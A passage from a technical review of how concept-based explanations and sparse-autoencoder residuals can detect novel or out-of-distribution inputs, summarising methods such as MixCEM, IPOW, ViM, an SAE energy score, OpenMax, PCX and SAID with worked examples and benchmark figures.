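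On Waterbirds, the original inventory had no concepts for bird parts. An automatic labelling method named three of the five new vectors "feathers", "wings" and "beak", which Choi and colleagues take as evidence that CONDA recovers missing concepts. They may be right, but the method chose the names from a list that included words related to "bird", "water" and "land". It accepted a name only if the vector's scores and the name's similarity to the images had a cosine similarity above 0.8. A match that close supports the name, but a word outside the list might fit better.

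Adaptation also made land concepts count in favour of "waterbird", because the water birds in the new images all stood on land. The new explanations describe the adapted model correctly, but the model has replaced one accidental association with another.

None of the five datasets contains a new class, and CONDA always predicts a known one. If it predicted "ski pants" for a spacesuit, its first step would move the concept vectors so that the spacesuit's scores became more like those of ski pants. CONDA is meant to remedy unstable concepts, but this step could make a missing concept harder to notice.

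### Leakage

Missing concepts reduce accuracy even on familiar images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained bottleneck models on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, once with all 112 concepts and once with a random quarter of them. A standard bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.5%. An ordinary network without concepts reached about 71%.

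Developers often close this gap by letting other information reach the final classifier. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with several numbers instead of one. These numbers depend on the image, so they can carry details beyond whether the concept is present. With a quarter of the concepts, a CEM reached 74.4%, more than the ordinary network. Other designs add a direct connection from the activation to the answer.

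Leakage is information that reaches the answer without passing through the named concepts. It makes the explanation incomplete, since two images with identical concept scores can receive different answers for reasons the user never sees. It also means a novel object can affect the answer both through wrong concepts and by bypassing the concepts.

### Why correcting the concepts can stop helping

Suppose the two-concept model also has a bypass. For familiar images, the third number in the activation lies between 0 and 1 and helps to recognise zebras by something no concept covers, such as their manes, so the model adds it to the zebra score. If a person again sets stripes and grass to zero for the activation (0, 0, 4), the zebra score is still 4 and "zebra" gets 98%. Without the bypass, the same correction brought it down to 50%.

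Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. The bypass carries values unlike any in training, and these values remain even after a person corrects every concept. In a standard bottleneck, each correction replaces a prediction with a fixed value that the final classifier was trained on, which brings the classifier's input closer to its training data.

They tested this by adding salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and correcting randomly chosen groups of concepts. A useful minimum is the accuracy of a classifier that receives only the corrected concepts, because a model that scores lower would do better without using the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the bird task with all 112 concepts.

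| Model | Familiar images, no correction | Noisy images, no correction | Noisy, 20% corrected | Noisy, 40% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 71.0 | 14.4 | 38.3 | 77.6 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with direct connection | 71.8 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 18.7 |
| CEM | 76.7 | 9.7 | 32.6 | 68.3 |
| IntCEM (a CEM trained to accept corrections) | 73.3 | 11.0 | 57.1 | 90.3 |
| MixCEM (the proposed model) | 76.6 | 17.3 | 62.2 | 90.8 |
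| Corrected concepts alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 49.5 |

With every concept corrected, the standard bottleneck reached 98.0% accuracy on both familiar and noisy images. The post-hoc bottleneck with a direct connection reached 88.1% on familiar images but only 50.3% on noisy ones, even though the corrected concepts are enough to identify every species. The CEM's accuracy fell much less, from 98.8% on familiar images to 96.1% on noisy ones. Leakage therefore does not inevitably cause poisoning, at least when a model's concepts are complete.

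### A bypass that closes when the model is uncertain

MixCEM keeps the bypass but reduces its influence when the concept predictions are uncertain. For each concept it learns one fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", which are the same for all images. To each it adds a correction r(x) that depends on the image:

c(x) = c̄ + (1 − H(p)) · r(x).

Here c̄ is the fixed vector, p is the predicted probability of the concept, and H(p) is the entropy of that prediction in bits. Entropy is 1 when p is 50%, which removes the image-dependent part, and 0 when p is 0% or 100%, which keeps all of it. Training also rewards the model for answering correctly from the fixed vectors and the true concepts alone, so that it can still answer when the image-dependent part is removed.

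The benefit is clearest when concepts are missing. On an animal task with only a tenth of its 85 concepts available, MixCEM scored 88.7% on familiar images and 16.7% on noisy ones without correction. With all available concepts corrected, it scored 98.0% and 83.7%. Its lead on the noisy images reached about 48 percentage points over the CEM and about 41 over IntCEM. On familiar images, before any correction, it scored at most about two points below the best concept model.

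Most of this success comes from correcting concepts. Before anyone intervened, the CEM scored 17.4% on the same noisy animal images, slightly more than MixCEM. A user without the time or knowledge to correct concepts would gain little from MixCEM on these images.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tried blurred, shrunken and rotated images, as well as a task that replaced handwritten digits with photographs of house numbers. In the digit task, the model had to judge whether 11 digits added up to more than a quarter of the maximum, with only five of the digits available as concepts. On the house numbers, with all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points higher than the CEM's, but only 3 points higher than that of ProbCBM, which also uses fixed concept vectors.

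These shifts all change how known content looks. A novel object is a harder test for MixCEM, because the bypass closes only if the concept predictions become uncertain. In the example above, the model predicts stripes with 92% probability for an object that has none. The entropy of that prediction is 0.41, so 59% of the image-dependent part would remain. Such cases seem realistic, since Li and colleagues' network classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

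Corrections also require a person who can judge the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM may fail to block the poisoning when a shift makes a concept unrecognisable even to an expert. An expert may also see a novel object clearly but be unable to describe it to the model, because corrections apply only to the listed concepts.

### Describing unknown objects through known concepts

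Some bottleneck models can at least label something "unknown". *Knowing the Unknown* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, IPOW, for open-world object detection, where a system must locate every object in an image, name those from known classes and mark the rest as unknown. People can later label the unknown objects so that the system learns them as new classes. Because IPOW scores each region of an image separately, it can mark one object as unknown without rejecting the whole image.

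IPOW splits the activation of each region into three parts, for discriminative, shared and background concepts. Discriminative concepts separate the known classes from one another. The researchers obtain them by asking a language model for the single visual attribute that best distinguishes each pair of classes. Shared concepts are attributes common to several known classes, such as wheels for buses and cars. The language model supplies 100 of these, and the system learns another 50 that have no names. Background concepts are the main directions of variation among regions without objects.

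The discriminative concepts explain why unknown objects receive known names. If the known classes include people and cats, the number of legs is enough to separate them, and a horse then counts as a cat. IPOW therefore checks whether the object also has the shared concepts expected of a cat:

S_known = S_class × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(0.8/n).

S_class is the class probability based on the discriminative concepts, and c₁ to cₙ are the scores of the n shared concepts that belong to the class. One low score pulls the whole product down. The score for "unknown" is

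S_unknown = max(S_shared, S_background) × (1 − the highest S_known),

where S_shared is the highest score of any shared concept and S_background measures how badly the background concepts reconstruct the region.

Suppose a model assigns a horse a 90% probability of being a cat, and the horse scores 0.9 for four legs, 0.8 for fur and 0.1 for whiskers, the cat's shared concepts. The known score falls to 0.9 × 0.072^(0.8/3) = 0.45. If S_background is no higher than 0.9, the unknown score is 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.50, so the model predicts "unknown". A real cat with a whiskers score of 0.9 and the same other values would get 0.80 for "cat" and 0.18 for "unknown".

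The main benchmark starts with 20 known classes and 60 unknown ones. The table shows what each group of concepts adds at this stage, with at most 100 unknown detections allowed per image.

| Version of the model | Unknown objects found | Unknown objects mistaken for a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative concepts only | 23.3% | 6,778 |
| With shared concepts | 45.4% | 6,264 |
| With background concepts as well | 50.4% | 6,264 |
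| With the shared-concept check as well | 50.1% | 3,648 |

CROWD, the previous leading system, found 42.9% and mistook 3,823. IPOW was also slightly better at detecting known objects. An older system, RandBox, lost less precision on known classes when unknown objects were present, which is another measure of confusion, but it found only 10.6% of the unknown objects. On aerial photographs, IPOW found 19.9% of the unknown objects, up from 2.8% for its base model. Even in its best result, IPOW missed about half of the unknown objects, and the recall measure does not account for background it wrongly marked as unknown.

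### Explanation or nearest match

IPOW's concepts can explain why it rejects a known class. In one image, another detector labelled a cow "dog", but IPOW marked it unknown because the cow had only some of the shared concepts expected of a dog. The scores for those concepts enter the formula, so they are part of the reason for the decision. The explanation is less complete when the unknown score comes from one of the 50 unnamed concepts or from the background test, since neither supplies a word for what the model detected.

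The description of the object itself is more like a nearest match, because every name comes from attributes of known classes. "Four legs" and "fur" can describe a horse correctly because a horse is largely a new combination of concepts already in the inventory. An object with a novel part would still receive only the names of familiar parts, and a strong match with one of them would raise its unknown score.

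Even when a concept's name fits the input, its score may not measure only the named feature. IPOW learns its shared concepts from labels that apply to whole classes, so every cat in training is labeled as having four legs, even when the legs aren't visible. The "four legs" score may therefore partly measure resemblance to known four-legged animals. Lv and colleagues show examples of plausible descriptions but do not measure how often the names fit unknown objects.

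Results on their second benchmark suggest that IPOW depends on unknown objects resembling known ones. This benchmark keeps broad groups of classes apart, so the unknown objects share fewer attributes with the known ones. IPOW found 34.7% of the unknown objects at the first stage, compared with 50.1% on the first benchmark. Differences in the training data may explain part of the drop, but Lv and colleagues say this benchmark is harder for IPOW because fewer concepts transfer.

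## Detecting novelty by what the inventory leaves unexplained

A list of wrong concepts can look just like a list of right ones, but the calculation that produces the list also gives evidence about how well the concepts fit, which the user never sees. With inventory A from the earlier examples, 64% of the activation (3, 0, 4) is unexplained, while a familiar striped image has no unexplained share. A large residual is therefore a possible sign of novel content. If the inventory is an SAE, other possible signs are that unusually many concepts are active or that some of the active concepts are rarely active.

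### Scoring the residual

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, built a detector on the residual without using named concepts. Their inventory is a set of directions along which a classifier's training activations extend furthest. To find these directions, they shift the origin so that the logits have no constant term, stack the training activations as the rows of a matrix X, and keep the eigenvectors of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalues (1,000 of them for BiT, one of their networks). These eigenvectors span the principal subspace, and the residual r is the part of an activation perpendicular to it. The length ‖r‖ alone can serve as a novelty score.

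The residual's length does not depend on which class the input resembles, so ViM combines it with the logits. It adds an imaginary "unknown" class with the logit l₀ = α‖r‖. The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length, which puts l₀ on the same scale as the real logits l₁, l₂ and so on. The novelty score is the softmax probability of the imaginary class:

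ViM = exp(l₀) / (exp(l₀) + Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)).

Suppose the principal subspace covers stripes and grass, the logits are 2a₁ for "zebra" and 2a₂ for "meadow", and α is 3. The activation (3, 0, 1) has a residual of length 1, so l₀ is 3, well below the zebra logit of 6, and the novelty score is 5%. Increasing the third coordinate to 4 raises l₀ to 12 and the score to 99.8%.

The table gives the AUROC (%) for BiT, which was trained on ImageNet. "Logits alone" uses ln Σᵢ exp(lᵢ), the part of ViM that does not involve the residual.

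| Unfamiliar images | Average residual length | Residual alone | Logits alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture (surface patterns) | 8.16 | 97.7 | 81.1 | 98.9 |
| ImageNet-O (images selected to fool detectors) | 5.16 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 83.9 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 5.04 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 91.5 |
| iNaturalist (plant and animal species) | 4.65 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 89.3 |

The residual detects novelty best in images of surface patterns, which look least like photographs of objects, and worst in images of plants and animals. Wang and colleagues suggest that ViM does only moderately well on iNaturalist because the residuals there are small.

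Later tests showed the same weakness. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, ran ViM on three ImageNet classifiers. For images far from ImageNet's classes, its average AUROC was about 93% with each classifier. For images close to those classes, it was between 72% and 77%, and ViM accepted more than 70% of them as familiar at the usual threshold. With ResNet-50, Karmacharya and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.2% for handwritten digits but only 65.2% for SSB-Hard, a collection of classes that closely resemble ImageNet's. Shin and Kim explain that images close to the known classes activate the directions typical of their predicted class much as familiar images do, so little is left over. A wrong concept name is also most likely to seem plausible for these images.

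ViM's subspace leaves out whole directions, but an SAE's concept vectors may together cover every direction, because they usually outnumber the values in the activation. An SAE still leaves a residual, mainly because it can use only a few concepts at once and its encoder is imperfect. ViM's results show that a residual can reveal novelty, but not how well an SAE's residual does so.

### The energy score

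Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine an SAE's residual with its active concepts. They reason that an unusual activation takes more information to describe, so the SAE will need more concepts, reconstruct the activation badly, or both. Their energy score is

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

Here x is the activation for one token, z is the list of concept scores, and the columns of D are the concept vectors, so Dz is the reconstruction. The constant s is the median squared reconstruction error on the SAE's training data. In the sum, zᵢ is the score of concept i and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that concept is active.

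The logarithm gives rare concepts more weight. A concept active on 0.1% of training examples adds log(0.999/0.001) = 6.9 for each unit of its score, and one active on 10% adds 2.2. A concept active on half the examples adds nothing, and a more common one lowers the total.

The sum depends on the concepts' scores as well as their number, so it is not a count of concepts, although Suresh and colleagues describe it as capturing one. Fifty concepts that are each active on 1% of training examples add 23 to the sum if each has a score of 0.1, and five such concepts add the same amount if each has a score of 1.

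The reported values suggest that the two terms are on different scales, even though the normalisation is meant to make them similar. The residual term is 1 for a token with the median error, yet ordinary stories had an average energy of 527.9. Unless a few tokens have enormous errors, nearly all of this comes from the active concepts. When half the words contained typos, the average rose to 568.7. For the residual term alone to produce that rise, the average squared error would have to grow by about 41 times the usual median. The paper does not report detection results for each term separately, so the method's success is weak evidence that residuals help detect novelty.

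### Tests with typos and unfamiliar styles

It is hard to know what a large language model has never seen, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word was split into tokens. The researchers created typos by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changing the capitalisation.

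The number of different concepts active in a story rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. With a typo in every word, the sixth layer's SAE had nearly 30% more active concepts than with the original text. The typos didn't change what the stories were about, so an ideal explanation would have kept most of the original concepts and perhaps added "misspelling". The extra concepts show that the text was unusual for the model, not that the inventory lacked entries for what the stories described.

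The energy score was a better detector than two common alternatives. The table gives the AUROC (%) for telling stories with typos from those without. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is.

| Share of words with typos | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81.5 | 76.2 | 57.3 |
| 80% | 99.9 | 98.2 | 78.4 |

With 20% typos, the energy score was almost uncorrelated with the other two measures, so combining them might help. The energy score also varied with style, averaging 527.9 for the stories, 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. For Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model trained on far more varied text, 80% typos raised the average from 771.8 to 858.9, but the scores for clean and misspelled text overlapped more.

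Suresh and colleagues give two ways to turn such measures into a decision. One is to flag any input whose energy is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average for familiar text. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the small model's detector accepted 97.7% of clean samples and flagged 99.8% of those with 80% typos. With a threshold of three, it accepted 99.8% of the clean samples and flagged 88.6% of those with typos.

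These results come from heavily corrupted text. The paper gives no such figures for 20% typos, but the AUROC of 81.5% allows a rough estimate. If the energies of clean and misspelled samples were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold of two standard deviations would catch only about 23% of the misspelled samples.

The other method is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around familiar examples and flags anything outside it. Using only the number of extra active concepts, it distinguished successful from unsuccessful jailbreak prompts (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules) with 67.8% accuracy.

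### Whether the extra concepts cause errors

Typos also made models less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. With typos in 5% of words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. The number of active concepts in Llama rose as its accuracy fell.

Part of the loss on MMLU may have come from memorised questions that the models no longer recognised. On MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions from training data, typos in 75% of the words reduced Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 65.3% to 59.5%. Llama's active concepts increased by up to 10.2%. The losses were smaller than on MMLU despite a much higher rate of typos, so these results support the general pattern but not the size of the MMLU drop.

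Neither test shows that the additional concepts caused the mistakes, because a typo could separately make a question harder to understand and activate more concepts. Suresh and colleagues came closer to testing causation by training Llama so that its concept scores for automatically transcribed speech moved towards the average scores for clean versions of the same passages. The share of questions answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean text. Most of the improvement therefore had little to do with concepts activated by transcription errors.

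The energy score did identify text that a model could learn more from. When Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on misspelled stories, training on those above the 70th percentile of energy gave a final loss more than 3% lower than training on those in the lowest tenth. Engineers could use the score to choose training data even if the concept names were meaningless.

### Why familiar inputs also leave residuals

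A residual is only useful as a warning if it is larger than those of familiar inputs, which are rarely zero. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses the best possible inventory under the objective

‖x − Dz‖² + 2λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

where every zᵢ is at least zero, every concept vector has length 1, and λ is the strength of the sparsity penalty (a constant offset is omitted here). If an activation is exactly 3 times one concept vector, the best score is not 3 but 3 − λ, which leaves a residual of length λ. Dorrell proves that adding concepts cannot improve a solution once no training activation has a residual longer than λ. With this objective, residuals up to that length are normal even when the inventory is as good as it can be.

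The size of ordinary residuals also varies between SAEs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for SAEs with 8,192 entries on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. With 32 active concepts, the residual for DINOv2-base, an image model, was about twice that for BGE-base, a text model. Allowing 128 active concepts reduced DINOv2-base's residual by about a quarter. A threshold chosen for one SAE would therefore not suit another.

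Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what these residuals contain. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on ordinary text and fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's residual from the original activation. Such a map works well where an SAE leaves out a direction entirely. With inventory A, for example, the residual of (a₁, a₂, a₃) is always (0, 0, a₃), a linear function of the activation.

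The map predicted about half of the residual, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Engels and colleagues divide the error into three parts:

- **Absent features** are concepts that a larger SAE would learn. They account for the part of the error that shrinks as the inventory grows.
- **Linear error** is predictable from the activation but is expected to remain even in very large SAEs. It may come from content that involves too many directions at once for a short list of concepts.
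- **Nonlinear error** is the part the map cannot predict. Much of it may come from the SAE's own mistakes in choosing and scoring concepts. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew, provided the number of active concepts stayed the same.

Only absent features count as missing concepts here, and the boundaries between the parts of the error are uncertain. The split between absent features and lasting linear error depends on extrapolating a trend to SAEs larger than any tested. New SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained when trained on the linear part and 59% when trained on the nonlinear part, a fairly small difference for parts that supposedly have different origins.

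When Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE encoder with a search for the best combination of the same concept vectors, total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens. A large residual can therefore mean that SAEs in general reconstruct a token poorly, even when the token is familiar.

### What later work adds

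Content that a general inventory lacks can show up in the linear part of the residual. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialised SAEs left a smaller residual, and less of it was linearly predictable, as one would expect if the general SAEs lacked clinical concepts. The linear part might therefore be a better sign of missing concepts than the whole residual, but neither this study nor the one by Engels and colleagues tests it as a detector.

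Some content ends up in the residual because it is spread across many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when variation is spread evenly over n directions and the inventory has one concept vector for each, a Top-K SAE with K active concepts recovers at most a share of the order of K log n / n. With 32 active concepts and 4,000 directions, that is around 7%, so nearly all of the variation stays in the residual whether or not it is novel.

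Conversely, a concept can be missing from the inventory yet leave little residual. Dorrell considers an inventory that has an entry for "dog" but none for "labrador". Since labradors appear only when "dog" is active, the best inventory must mix the labrador direction into the "dog" entry, even if the two directions are at right angles. A missing concept can stay in the residual more easily if it varies widely while the known concepts are inactive. A blend of wrong concepts can even reduce the residual to zero, as in the earlier example with hedge and gravel.

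The unexplained share can also be small because another part of the activation is very large. In some language models, a single direction accounts for almost all of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models tested, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction ranged from 12% to 33%. The same can happen with a single input. If (3, 0, 4) had a fourth number, 100, that the inventory reproduced perfectly, its unexplained share would fall from 64% to 0.16%, although the novel content would be unchanged. A detector should therefore remove any such dominant direction before measuring the residual.

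Published figures are also hard to compare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that researchers use "dark matter" for several quantities with different denominators, including unexplained variance in activations and the share of prompts that a judge considers unexplained. These quantities are not interchangeable when setting a normal level for residuals.

Dorrell's theory offers a different check. In an optimal inventory, no concept should be active only when another is. An SAE trained on web text for GPT-2 small had no violations among 14 million pairs of concepts on its training data, and it also passed on English Wikipedia. It failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One entry that responded to islands and beaches in web text was active on nested indentation in code. The check can show that an inventory no longer suits its inputs, but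 it requires many inputs and can't be used to assess a single explanation.

### When the number of active concepts is fixed

In a Top-K SAE, the number of active concepts is almost useless for detecting novelty. For example, the SAE in *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) selects 128 of 7,680 concepts for every image, familiar or not. Suresh and colleagues therefore use only SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the scores, which lets the number vary. The strength and rarity of the selected concepts can still vary in a Top-K SAE, but Suresh and colleagues did not test such SAEs.

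Oh and colleagues see a disadvantage in letting the number of active concepts vary. They argue that an SAE with such a penalty may respond to a novel image with weak activity across many concepts, which makes the image harder to distinguish from familiar ones. Suresh and colleagues treat the additional activity as the signal of novelty. The two groups studied different kinds of input, and neither tested both types of SAE on the same novel inputs.

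Whether the number of active concepts rises or falls may also depend on the input. Typos raised the number in text, as did shuffling words in the earlier experiments. But in the experiments on the familiarity hypothesis, fewer features responded strongly to novel objects than to known ones. Those experiments measured the network's own features rather than SAE concepts. If SAE concepts behave similarly, a detector that flags only unusually long lists of active concepts would miss such objects.

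### What a user can learn from a residual

If an input's residual is much larger than those of comparable familiar inputs, a user can conclude that the listed concepts miss something in the activation. This is useful even when every listed concept is correct, as with the striped object in the earlier example.

The residual does not identify what is missing. The vector (0, 0, 4) could come from a new object, an unusual camera or a familiar concept that the SAE reconstructs badly. To name it, developers need other inputs with similar residuals, which they can also use to train new concepts.

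The size of the residual also does not show whether the missing content affected the answer. The residual (0, 0, 4) does not change one of the two zebra scores used earlier, 2a₁, but it raises the other, 2a₁ + a₃, from 6 to 10.

A method can check this by comparing the network's answer for the reconstruction, h(â), with its actual answer, h(a). The unexplained residual affected the answer only if the two differ, and even then the cause may not be a missing concept. Engels and colleagues restored the linear and nonlinear parts of the residual separately in Gemma 2 9B, and each improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The SAE's own errors can therefore also change an answer, even on ordinary text.

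## Detecting novelty by comparing an input's concepts with those usual for its class

Wrong concepts can be evidence that an input is novel. The larger inventory in the earlier example reproduces (3, 0, 4) exactly as stripes, hedge and gravel, so the residual is zero. But if the network classifies the input as a zebra, hedge and gravel are unusual concepts to find. Suppose zebra photographs average 3 for stripes, 1 for grass, and 0 for hedge and gravel. The cosine similarity between these averages and the input's scores (3 for stripes, 2.5 each for hedge and gravel) is 0.61, compared with 0.95 for a plain striped image that scores 3 for stripes and 0 for everything else.

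Several detectors record which concepts usually occur with each class and flag inputs that depart from the pattern of their predicted class. A real zebra between a hedge and a gravel path could also score 0.61, so an unusual pattern may come from a new combination of known concepts as well as from a missing concept.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, the replacement for softmax that Bendale and Boult introduced in 2015, is an early form of this idea in which the known classes in effect serve as the concepts. It uses the pattern of all the logits, which is 1,000 numbers for ImageNet. A photograph of a great white shark also raises the scores for other sharks, whales and large fish, but not for birds or baseballs.

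For each class, Bendale and Boult average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. They then measure the distance of each of these images from the average and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. This type of distribution comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. The fitted distribution converts a new image's distance from the average into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.

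OpenMax then takes the ten highest logits and moves a share of each to a new "unknown" class. The share is the outlier probability multiplied by a weight that falls with rank, from 0.9 for the top class to 0 for the tenth. Softmax over all 1,001 scores gives the final probabilities. (The formula printed in the paper uses the complement of the outlier probability, apparently by mistake, since that would penalise images close to the average.)

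For example, suppose an image scores 12 for "baseball" and zero for the other 999 classes. Softmax gives "baseball" a probability of 99%. If the image has a 90% probability of being an outlier among baseballs, OpenMax moves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score, or 9.72, to "unknown", which gets a probability of 94%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. They used 50,000 photographs from categories AlexNet was trained on, 15,000 from other categories, and 15,000 artificial images designed to score highly for some class. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It was especially good at rejecting the artificial images, because designing such an image raises the score of one class without raising those of related classes to match.

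On a vision transformer, Oh and colleagues found that OpenMax performed worse than the relative Mahalanobis distance, a later method that compares activations directly. OpenMax had an average AUROC of 83.0% and an FPR95 of 68.8%, compared with 87.6% and 43.4% for the later method.

OpenMax can also reject an image in which everything is familiar. One ImageNet photograph shows an agama, a kind of lizard, and a jeep. OpenMax rejected "agama" for the whole photograph, but accepted "agama" and "jeep" when Bendale and Boult cropped the photograph to show each separately.

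TCAV's developers suggested a related check in 2017. They altered images so that a network classified them as zebras with at least 99% confidence. Some were almost pure noise, and others were photographs of something else with changes too small to see. In both cases, the TCAV scores had a different distribution from those of real zebras. They proposed storing the usual distribution for each class and raising an alert when suspicious images depart from it. They did not measure how often such an alert would be right. Because a TCAV score describes a set of images, the check cannot assess a single image.

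### Concepts that explain the classifier but not the detector

Comparing concepts can reveal novelty only if the concept scores keep the information that distinguishes novel inputs. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) measured how much of this information the scores keep. They replaced a network's activations with reconstructions from the scores, then reran the classifier and an existing detector.

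They define two measures, each using the best reconstruction that training can find:

- **Classification completeness** is (accuracy with the reconstruction − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).
- **Detection completeness** is (AUROC with the reconstruction − 50%) / (original AUROC − 50%).

A detection completeness of 1 means that the reconstruction loses no performance, and 0 means that performance falls to chance. If the reconstruction lowers a detector's AUROC from 90% to 70%, the detection completeness is 0.5.

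A set of concepts can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The two-concept inventory reconstructs (3, 0, 4) as (3, 0, 0). If the zebra logit is 2a₁, the classifier's prediction stays the same, but a detector that relied on the third number can no longer distinguish the input from an ordinary striped image.

A third measure, concept separability, measures how far apart the concept scores of inputs the detector accepts are from those of inputs it rejects. It is the trace of S_w⁻¹S_b, where the matrix S_b describes the gap between the two groups' averages and S_w describes the spread within the groups. When separability is high, a person can see from the concept scores why the detector accepted one input and rejected another.

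Choi and colleagues tested five detectors on a network trained to recognise 50 kinds of animal, using photographs of places as the unfamiliar images. Concepts learned only to preserve the classifier's answers had a classification completeness of 0.98 to 0.99, but a detection completeness of 0.67 to 0.77. Concepts that explain a classifier's answers almost perfectly can therefore still explain poorly why a detector flags an input. Training the concepts to also preserve the detector's scores and separate accepted from rejected inputs raised detection completeness to between 0.94 and 0.97 without lowering classification completeness.

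The detector also needed more concepts than the classifier, and more specific ones. In one comparison, the classifier had 44 distinct concepts and the detector had 100. For collies, the classifier's most important concepts were vaguely dog-like, while the detector's were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face".

The explanation shows an input's concept scores beside the average for accepted inputs of the same class. In one case, the classifier labelled a horse "collie", and the detector flagged it. The horse's concepts were unusual for a collie, but horses were a known class, so the flag did not imply that a concept was missing. In another case, the detector accepted a photograph of a place as a collie because its score for "furry dog skin" was as high as a real collie's. Choi and colleagues note that the photograph did contain fur, which makes the error understandable.

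This approach needs a sample of unfamiliar images during training, and Choi and colleagues used COCO. Concepts that separate those images from familiar ones may not separate the novel content in images the network is given later. Choi and colleagues also did not test whether the explanations help people.

### How the network uses its concepts

An input can contain the usual concepts for its class while the network relies on them in an unusual way. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, therefore compare each concept's contribution to the class score, called its relevance, instead of its activation. Their method, PCX, treats each neuron in a layer as a concept. It computes relevances with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the neurons of earlier layers.

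PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell-shaped clusters, to the relevances of each class's training images. A class can have several clusters because it can have several typical patterns. Flamingos standing in water, for instance, form one cluster. The centre of each cluster is a prototype. If an input's relevances are improbable under the mixture for its predicted class, PCX treats the input as unfamiliar. Subtracting a prototype from the input's relevances then shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. For one flamingo, the network relied more than usual on water and less on the colour red.

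Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on three networks trained to recognise 200 species of bird. PCX detected unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for the highest softmax probability and 80.8% for the Mahalanobis distance. The unfamiliar images were scenes, surface patterns and ImageNet objects other than birds, so the test included no unfamiliar birds. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a detector based on the logits did slightly better than PCX.

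They also tested whether PCX could tell closely related ImageNet classes apart, such as different kinds of cat. The AUROC was between 71% and 83%, depending on the network. Using average activations instead of relevances reduced it to between 56% and 61%. The networks were trained to separate these classes, so a species absent from training would probably be harder to distinguish.

The concepts usual for a class can also reflect the network's mistakes. PCX accepted a blurred photograph of a scene as a "Windsor tie" because the network relied on a blur concept for both the photograph and real ties. Many of the training photographs of ties were low-resolution, so the network had learned to associate blur with ties. Similarly, the most characteristic concept for "carton" was a Chinese watermark. An ordinary-looking explanation therefore shows that the network is behaving as it did in training,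 but not necessarily that it has recognised the object.

### SAID

SAID, the detector that Karmacharya and colleagues built in 2026, makes the comparison with SAE concepts at several depths of a network. For each chosen layer l and each class c, it stores μ(c, l), the average of the SAE's concept scores over the class's training images. For a new input, it then does the following:

1. Find the class ĉ that the network predicts.
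2. Compute the concept scores z(l) at each layer with that layer's SAE.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between z(l) and μ(ĉ, l) at each layer.
4. Average these similarities over the layers, and flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

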